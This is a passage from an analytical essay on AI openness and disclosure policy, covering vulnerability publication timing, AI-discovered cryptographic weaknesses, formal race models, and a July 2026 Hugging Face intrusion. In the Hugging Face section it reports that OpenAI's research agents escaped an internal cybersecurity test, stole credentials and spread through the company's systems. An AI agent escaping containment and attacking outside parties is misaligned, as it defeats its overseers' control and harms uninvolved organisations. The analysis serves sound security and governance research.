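| Master-key lock, published at once | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Publishing speeds up the repair in both cases, but with the lock, defenders act four years sooner and attackers five. Privately warning the software maker would remove even the one month of danger, as long as the patch came out before the details. This wouldn't work for the lock, because nobody can privately warn every owner of a building with a master key.

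Some knowledge has almost no defensive use. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, which could have helped India and Pakistan build bombs but would not have helped anyone build better shelters.

### Why AI research may be closer to the lock

When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One of the two Brown University students who replicated the model used the same comparison to criticize the policy, arguing that software security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. But a month is long enough for software because a patch takes only weeks.

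Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but banks and telephone companies would have to monitor calls and accept false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news, the articles that its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

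Publishing may also tell defenders little they don't already know. Where a company such as Facebook has to provide the defence, its researchers are probably more likely than the attackers to have the insight already. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue from examples, so the size of that fraction is unknown.

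AI and software security have also become harder to separate since 2020, because AI models can now find software flaws. Unlike publishing a single flaw, releasing such a model can expose more flaws than developers can patch quickly, even if each one can be patched. If a model finds 1,000 flaws and developers can fix 100 a month, fixing them all takes ten months. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, lets them start fixing the flaws before attackers can use the model to find them.

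### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

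The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a code patch can't remove them and users have to switch to a different kind of cryptography. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, already provide one. They are meant to resist future quantum computers, and these weaknesses don't affect them. Because this alternative existed, the companies could recommend a defence without revealing the attack. That is harder with ordinary software, because a patch can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new.

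Two separate discoveries suggest that other groups with similar models could find the weaknesses too. But both came from companies with some of the strongest models in the world, so they are weaker evidence that criminals or smaller states could do the same. Without the dates, outsiders also can't tell how close together the discoveries were, or whether a rumour about one prompted the other. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, other spy agencies might have known too, and secrecy would protect people less than it seems to.

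Adopting the defence will take years. The two companies now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. It gives 2030 as the deadline for federal agencies to complete the switch, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by two to ten months, depending on the measure. The wait may be longer this time because the discoveries came from unreleased models, but a model that can find the weaknesses might still be available for anyone to download before many of these systems are safe.

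A simple calculation shows why a warning without the methods could be the best policy. Suppose owners replace vulnerable systems at a steady pace over *T* years, and attackers can exploit the weakness after *t* years. The average system is then exposed for (*T* − *t*)²/2*T* years. With invented values:

| Policy | Attackers ready after (years) | Last system replaced after (years) | Average exposure (years) |
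|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Publish the methods | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Warn people, withhold the methods | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| The same, but the warning helps attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

In this example, a warning is slightly better than silence even if it halves the time attackers need. To be as good as a warning that gave attackers no help, publishing the methods would have to persuade owners to finish in about two and a quarter years instead of four.

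The calculation leaves out messages that attackers have already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Suppose a company switches to new encryption in June 2027, and a message it sent the day before has to stay secret for ten years. If the old encryption turns out to be breakable, anyone who recorded the message has until June 2037 to learn how. No later upgrade can protect such messages, so the weakness is like the one in Blaze's lock.

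### What the warning gave away

A warning specific enough to act on can also help attackers. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved algorithms, but didn't say that anyone had broken them. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from this list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considers reliable. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it. But if outsiders could narrow down the possibilities within days, attackers could too.

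Vagueness also hurts defenders. Soghoian argues that people who don't know which algorithms are affected will panic and rush their upgrades, which costs more than a planned switch and can take important systems offline. Soghoian believes the cryptographers who could explain the problem are sworn to secrecy. Naming the algorithms without publishing the attack might let owners deal with the most urgent systems first, but it would also show attackers where to look.

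Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a different set of AI discoveries, about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, after first showing them to the government and outside cryptographers. Publishing them fits the framework, because attackers can't use the results today, while cryptographers can already use them to choose safer designs. The proposed attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. However, the results made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the standards that everyone is now hurrying to adopt, so owners who switch to them may have to switch again.

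### Should the research slow down?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while defenders assess them and prepare, but she opposes slowing research. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

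The US government appears to be moving toward tighter control of AI cryptography research. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the companies' research in this area and had proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the agency.

Whether a slowdown would help depends mostly on how soon attackers would make the discoveries themselves. If a hostile state would find a weakness in a year, stopping American research deprives defenders of a year's warning. If nobody else could find it for ten years, the research creates a secret that someone might steal. The two separate discoveries support Goldwasser's view, at least for well-funded adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a practical reason to continue, because they run these tests to learn what a model can do before they release it. A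 company that stopped testing could unknowingly sell attackers a model that breaks encryption.

### Who used open weights in the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of its machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal data, but the company found no sign that they had changed any public models.

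To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender investigating an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and the company did it without sending the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside.

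Press coverage gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used it to detect the attack. In its own account, Hugging Face credits detection to a monitoring system based on unnamed language models. It mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards, and doesn't say that the model stopped the attack.

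The attackers didn't need open weights. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it, but OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, and a research model that OpenAI had never released carried out much of the attack. GLM-5.2's open weights helped only the defenders in this incident. In another incident, they could help an attacker whose requests a commercial model would refuse, since anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.2.

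Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the capabilities that attackers already have. His business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Developers could instead give verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Those teams would no longer have their requests blocked, but they would still have to send their data to another company.

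Open weights help defenders in time only if they have prepared. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, because the attacker chooses when it happens. Smaller organisations may not have the hardware or staff to do this.

The flaws that let the agents in could be patched, and Hugging Face closed them by July 16, the same week it detected the attack. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) described both ways in and gave examples of the agents' commands. By then the details were of little use for attacking Hugging Face, but other companies could use them to check their own systems.

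### The missing numbers

Shevlane and Dafoe don't measure any of their factors, and they call for more work on how to measure them. Calculating exposure requires estimates of when attackers would learn something without publication, how much sooner they would learn it with publication, and how quickly defenders would respond in each case. Comparing a weakness in web encryption with one in hotel locks would also require an estimate of the damage done per year of exposure.

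Later estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking show roughly when anyone will be able to download a model with a given level of skill, but not how many attackers will use it. The government's deadlines show when agencies are supposed to switch to new cryptography, but many may miss them.

It is harder to measure how soon publishing helps attackers, because they rarely report when they learned a method or which model they used. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model even with a detailed log of the attack, and a criminal group, unlike OpenAI, would have had no reason to come forward.

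## Why are there so few formal models of openness?

In 2020, there were few formal models of any aspect of the AI race. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) cited only two. Researchers have since published many models of the trade-off between safety and speed. Whether models of openness have lagged behind depends on which models are counted.

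Much of the work on safety and speed goes back to *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers choose between safe development and faster unsafe development. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* added rewards and punishments to that game, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) changed who competes with whom. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) instead used Armstrong and colleagues' model and let developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In economics, *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) has firms choose how far to exclude people who do not pay.

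| Players choose | Models | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How much safety to give up for speed | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; *To regulate or not* and its successors | Chance of disaster, or how common unsafe development becomes |
| Safety, and whether to promise away windfall profits | *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* | How safe the race is |
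| When to deploy, slow down or stop | Stafford and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh | Chance of disaster, and whether restraint lasts |
| Whether to share or hide findings | Strevens; Heesen; Song and Zhao; Baker and Mezzetti | Who finishes first or gets the credit |
| Whether to warn others of a danger | Ding | Chance of an accident |
| Whether to trade technology for restraint | Stafford and Trager | Race or bargain |
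| Computing for research, and whether to share | Young | Whether cooperation lasts |
| Open or closed models | Mladenovic and colleagues | Each developer's position and lead |
| Openness, often with a price | Xu and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; *Open Sourcing GPTs*; Jamison and Yu; *Beyond Private or Public* | Profit, quality, or how much firms share |

The table leaves out many variants of the safety game, but it shows that models of sharing are not especially scarce. However, there is no model in which a developer chooses both how open and how careful to be, its openness helps its rivals, and the result shows who reaches a capability first. Young's model and Stafford and Trager's come closest, but sharing doesn't help rivals in Young's equations, and Stafford and Trager leave out spending on safety.

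The models of sharing are also recent. Apart from Stafford and Trager's 2022 bargaining model, every model in the table in which AI developers choose what to share dates from 2025 or 2026, although Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 version of Xu and colleagues' paper. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a broad literature review that predates most of this work, groups formal models under headings such as risky races, information sharing, agreements and the trade-off between safety and performance, but has no heading for openness.

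Formal models of computing power are also scarce in that review, which lists only one, on how the price of computing affects spending on safety. This suggests that openness lags behind the safety game in formal modelling, but not behind AI governance as a whole. The evidence is weak because the reviewer expected to have missed at least 30% of the relevant work.

Research on computing power has relied more on measurement, using units that have no equivalent for openness. The research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) cites records of computing performance for a given price that go back to 1900, and an estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Governments can also write rules in these units. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) notes that an American executive order used the amount of training computation to define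 which models needed special attention.

### Was the 2026 race model the first?

Mladenovic and colleagues present their model as the first of the AI race in which players choose between open and closed. This claim is defensible if a race means several developers trying to get ahead of each other in research. In the market model of Xu and colleagues, no developer does any research. Qiu and colleagues include only one developer of general models, and *Open Sourcing GPTs* follows one company that competes with a free alternative. Young's model has several developers who can share, but sharing does not hurt their position in the race.

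Economists were using game theory to study open source as a rational choice long before Mladenovic and colleagues. The same paper makes a broader statement that overlooks this work, expressing the hope that it is "a first step" toward such an understanding. Qiu and colleagues and *Open Sourcing GPTs* both cite a 2006 model of competition between Windows and Linux, and Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2019 model of the choice between fully open and fully closed technology.

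The omission matters because the market models explain the gains from opening that the race model assumes. The race model also includes how a release affects rivals' research, which the market models mostly leave out.

### Why the safety game spread

The safety game is popular partly because it takes only a few numbers to write down. In each round, developers divide a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer has speed 1 and loses *c*, while an unsafe one has speed *s* and loses nothing. Pham and colleagues use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If both developers are safe, each gets 4/2 − 1 = 1. If only one is safe, it gets 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and its rival gets 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4. If neither is safe, each gets 2.

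Being unsafe therefore has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. The choice becomes nontrivial only when the model includes a chance that unsafe work ends in a setback. Some versions add the chance that customers discover the unsafe work and reject the product.

Other researchers could change one part of this game. They have varied the network of competitors, added incentives, raised the number of players to five, and replaced imaginary players with people and language models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that a few simple strategies reproduce how participants behaved. Evidence like this came about seven years after the first version of the game.

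AI governance researchers had no such template for openness until recently. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* lists disclosing information among the choices that affect a race, along with lobbying, monitoring and punishing rivals. It adds the windfall promise to its model instead, because its aim was to find behaviour that would make the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues had already built a model that could include the promise.

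### Does openness have too many parts to model?

A model of openness needs more parameters than the safety game. For three developers, Mladenovic and colleagues need 12: three starting positions, three gains from a developer's own openness and six gains to rivals. For ten developers, they need 110. If each developer can separately share its methods, code, data, weights, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, the model needs 66 parameters for just three developers.

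Even these totals hold only if each gain stays the same whatever else is public. Mladenovic and colleagues say they assumed this to avoid an exponential number of variables. Without that assumption, three developers with seven things each to share have about two million possible combinations of choices, each with its own result for every developer.

Modellers can avoid this by putting openness on a single scale from 0 to 1, as Qiu and colleagues do. They call the scale a modelling abstraction and suggest treating openness as multidimensional in future work. The scale can hide differences that matter to a race. For example, a developer that releases its weights but not its methods could score 0.5, as could one that does the reverse, even though the two releases help rivals in different ways.

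Governments also differ on what counts as open, so the same release could qualify in one country but not in another. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act excludes paid products from its open-source exemptions, whereas Singapore's framework calls for all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model. An American bill mentions open-source models without defining them.

Complexity can't be the whole explanation. Safety also has many parts, including testing, monitoring, security and delayed release, yet modellers have reduced them to "safe" and "unsafe". That simplification distorts less than it would for openness, because most safety measures take time and reduce risk, whereas the parts of openness can have opposing effects. Publishing a training method can shorten the leader's lead, while publishing a safety technique can help the leader make better use of the lead that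 remains.

### What outsiders can't observe

Spillovers are hard to measure. Xu and colleagues include a number for how useful an incumbent's published material is to an entrant, but they vary it to see what happens rather than estimate it. Mladenovic and colleagues likewise have no data on what rivals gain from a release. In his research agenda, Dafoe listed computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the main inputs to AI progress and asked whether researchers could find usable measures of them. Secret insights are harder to count than chips or money, which are fairly easy to count.

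No natural experiment isolates the effect of publication either. The closest is Mahyar Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs*, which studies the release of LLaMA. Habibi knew of no earlier evidence on whether open-source software stimulates research. He measured researchers' activity, but not whether any developer caught up with the leader.

Missing data explain why nobody has tested the models of openness, but not why there are so few. Nobody has measured the chance that careless AI development causes a disaster, yet researchers have built dozens of model variations around it. *To regulate or not* even argues that the lack of data is a reason to build models, because a model can show which outcomes are possible under which conditions.

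### Separate literatures

Philosophers of science have studied when rivals share discoveries, economists have studied when companies give software away, and AI governance researchers have studied races. These groups seldom use each other's work. Mladenovic and colleagues cite 26 sources and Qiu and colleagues cite 30, but they share only two, the EU's AI Act and Meta's paper on LLaMA, neither of which is a formal model.

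| | Models of the AI race | Economics of open source | Philosophy of sharing in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Yes | One general paper on open-source software, but none of the 2025 market models | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Open Sourcing GPTs* (its review of earlier work) | No | Yes | No |

Mladenovic and colleagues also cite Dafoe's agenda but not Bostrom's paper on openness, although Dafoe recommends that paper in his discussion of closing research.

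Researchers who don't know each other's work can mistakenly think they are first. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, model regulators and AI companies in a game where one side moves first and the other responds. They believed they were the first to analyse AI governance with game theory, but *To regulate or not* had used it four years earlier to study when an AI race needs regulation.

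The economists' sources would be useful to race modellers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* cites nineteenth-century ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England, who freely exchanged improvements to blast furnaces, and similar sharing among steam engineers and makers of flat-panel displays. These competing companies published without a priority rule like the one in science. But many were small firms with little research of their own, so they are a better guide to why followers share than to why a rich leader might.

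The division between fields is probably a better explanation than scarce data for why the existing work has not been combined. The necessary work exists, but it is split among researchers trained in different traditions. This explanation is less convincing for the years before 2025, when there was little work on AI openness to combine.

The policy debate may have been a more important reason for the shortage of models in those years. Most people who argued about openness feared misuse and wanted to know whether a developer should release a particular model. *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, whose 18 authors came from AI companies, universities and civil society, argues that developers should weigh the extra risk and benefit of each release against what is already available. That approach suits a decision about one model and doesn't need a theory of how rivals respond.

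### What research agendas asked for

In his agenda, Dafoe called directly for work that adapts existing models of technology and arms races, and he named openness among the factors to include. Four years later, Cottier ended his study of GPT-3 with a list of follow-up questions, most of them about measurement. The April 2024 meeting behind *Beyond Open vs. Closed* produced seventeen questions, none about who gets a capability first.

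| Question | Source | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How does openness affect a race? | Dafoe | Partial. One race model has open and closed as choices, but it leaves out safety |
| Is a race more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead? | Dafoe | Several models, with different answers |
| Can a leader keep its lead by closing its research? | Dafoe | Leaders have closed their research, but nobody has measured how much lead this gained them |
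| How sure can a leader be of its rivals' performance? | Dafoe | Models of what better information would do, but little data on what developers believe |
| How long do open versions of leading models take to appear? | Cottier | Many estimates for language models |
| How much do leaks, theft and spying contribute? | Cottier | Counts of some incidents, but not of the time they saved rivals |
| How much cheaper is following than leading? | Cottier | No general estimate |
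| How much does releasing weights matter? | Bateman and colleagues | More examples, but no controlled comparison |

Researchers have made the most progress where they could measure something from public releases or adapt an existing model. The best example of what models can contribute is the question of whether a narrow lead makes a race more dangerous. Dafoe called this plausible but asked if it was a robust conclusion, citing a 2004 model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. Later work has shown that the answer depends on how hostile the racers are and whether they can respond to each other.

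Some of Cottier's questions would have taken little time to pursue. He thought case studies of DALL-E and the Go program AlphaGo Zero would take a week each, and collecting data on how long open versions of many other breakthroughs took to appear would take a month. He had already seen a brief account of AlphaGo Zero, whose first convincing open version came from Facebook after about two years. That is close to the gap for GPT-3, though two cases are far too few to show a typical delay. He advised against another study as broad as his own and recommended narrower questions that are easier to isolate.

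In the seventeen questions of 2024, Bateman and colleagues observed that each new release may matter less as open models become more numerous and more capable. In a formal model, a rival's gain from a release should therefore depend on what the rival can already download, but the 2026 race model assumes that it does not.

### Would more models help?

A sceptic could still doubt that more models are worth building, because the effect of openness changes direction when certain numbers change, and nobody can estimate those numbers. A modeller who wants a particular answer can therefore probably find assumptions that produce it. The existing models support this doubt. In *Beyond Private or Public*, stronger knowledge spillovers make every firm more open, while Mladenovic and colleagues find that a developer has less reason to open its model the more its best rival would gain. They also warn that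 their exact rule is "highly sensitive to the accuracy of all parameters".

This is a good argument against using any one model to predict what will happen. It is weaker as an argument against modelling, because some of the unknown numbers may turn out not to matter. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how. When both sides know the gap between them, the leader's safety is

safety = lead / (cost of safety × enmity)

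where the cost of safety is the capability a developer must give up to be completely safe. (In the original model this cost is 1.) Suppose a publication reduces the lead by a fraction *x*, enmity by a fraction *y* and the cost of safety by a fraction *z*. Unless the leader was already completely safe, publishing makes it safer if

1 − *x* > (1 − *y*)(1 − *z*)

The original lead, enmity and cost have all cancelled out. To find the direction of the effect, a researcher needs only the three proportional changes. Cottier's estimates for the GPT-3 papers give a rough range for the first of them, if a lead in months is proportional to a lead in capability:

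| Lead lost through publication | Fall in the cost of safety needed to make up for it | The same, if enmity also falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of 15 (7%) | 7% | None |
| 6 months of 20 (30%) | 30% | 22% |
| 18 months of 32 (56%) | 56% | 51% |

At the low end, a slightly friendlier relationship between developers is enough, while at the high end, publishing has to roughly halve what developers give up for safety. Someone who is confident that a paper on training methods would barely affect enmity or what developers give up for safety can conclude that publishing it makes this race more dangerous, even without knowing how long the lead is.

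The sceptic can reply that the formula holds only in this model. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, developers can respond when a rival speeds up, so a smaller lead need not mean less safety. A researcher should repeat the exercise in models with different structures. If the direction of the result depends on the same number in most of them, that number is worth paying to measure. If it depends on a different number each time, the sceptic has a stronger case, and the money would be better spent finding out which kind of race developers are in.

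### What a fuller model would contain

A useful next formal model would have at least three players: two leading developers with closed models and a follower that releases weights. Later versions could add smaller developers and a regulator. Every three months, each player would divide its computing power between capability and safety research, and decide what to publish and whether to release its latest AI model or keep it in-house.

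A formal model would need to give each type of openness a different effect. Publishing methods would speed up rivals' research. Releasing weights would give everyone at least the released model's capability but would help little with the next advance. Sharing safety techniques would make safety easier to achieve and might also improve a rival's product. Disclosing a capability would change only what rivals believe about the gap between developers and about what is possible.

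Leaks belong in the same equation as publication. Suppose developer *j* produces *n* units of new insight a month and publishes a share *p* of them. A share *l* of the rest reaches developer *i* anyway, and *i* can use a share *u* of whatever reaches it. Its monthly gain from *j* is then

*u* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *l*) × *n*

Publishing everything instead of nothing adds *u*(1 − *l*)*n*, so the more a developer leaks, the less difference its openness makes. In the first section's example, A produces 10 units a month, B produces 8, and the capability takes 120. If B can use half of what reaches it:

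| Share of A's secrets that reach B anyway | B finishes if A publishes nothing (months) | B finishes if A publishes everything | Time B gains from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

A model without leaks could therefore overstate the effect of openness several times over. A realistic model would include both leaks and delay, since leaked insights often arrive later than published ones.

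Some of the numbers are within reach, but others would require developers to open their records to an auditor:

| Part of the model | Data that would fix it |
|---|---|
| Each developer's computing power | Chip purchases, data-centre capacity and company accounts |
| How much of a published method rivals can use | Audited dates on which rivals adopted insights, with some published at random and others held back |
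| What released weights add | The same research project with and without access to the weights |
| What a safety technique costs and gives away | Training runs with and without the technique, tested for both safety and capability |
| Effect of disclosing a capability | Rivals' confidential forecasts and research plans before and after an announcement |
| Leaks | Staff moves, distillation traffic and security audits, matched with later changes in rivals' methods |
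| Timing | Confidential records of when a developer reached a capability and when it released it |
| Safety effort | The share of computing power and staff time that goes to safety work |
| Enmity | Private surveys of company leaders, checked against how they behave in negotiations |
| Chance of a disaster | No direct measurement, so a range of values |

Even this model would have too many numbers if every developer gained a different amount from every kind of release. With three developers and seven kinds of release, it would need 42 numbers for the gains to rivals. A modeller could reduce these to 13 by giving each developer one number for how much it has to share and another for how well it learns, giving each kind of release one number for how useful it is, and multiplying them. But this would assume that the same kinds of release are most useful to every developer, ruling out the possibility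 that methods mainly help developers with many chips while weights mainly help those with few. Giving each kind of release a separate value for each of these two groups would keep that possibility with 17 numbers, if developers in the same group learn equally well.

The first version could be even smaller, with two developers, two things to share (training methods and safety techniques) and one rate of leakage. It could still show when publishing helps safety work enough to outweigh the lost lead. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding more competing developers to their market model, and Mladenovic and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty and public promises to their race model. Both extensions would be useful, but neither includes a choice about safety.
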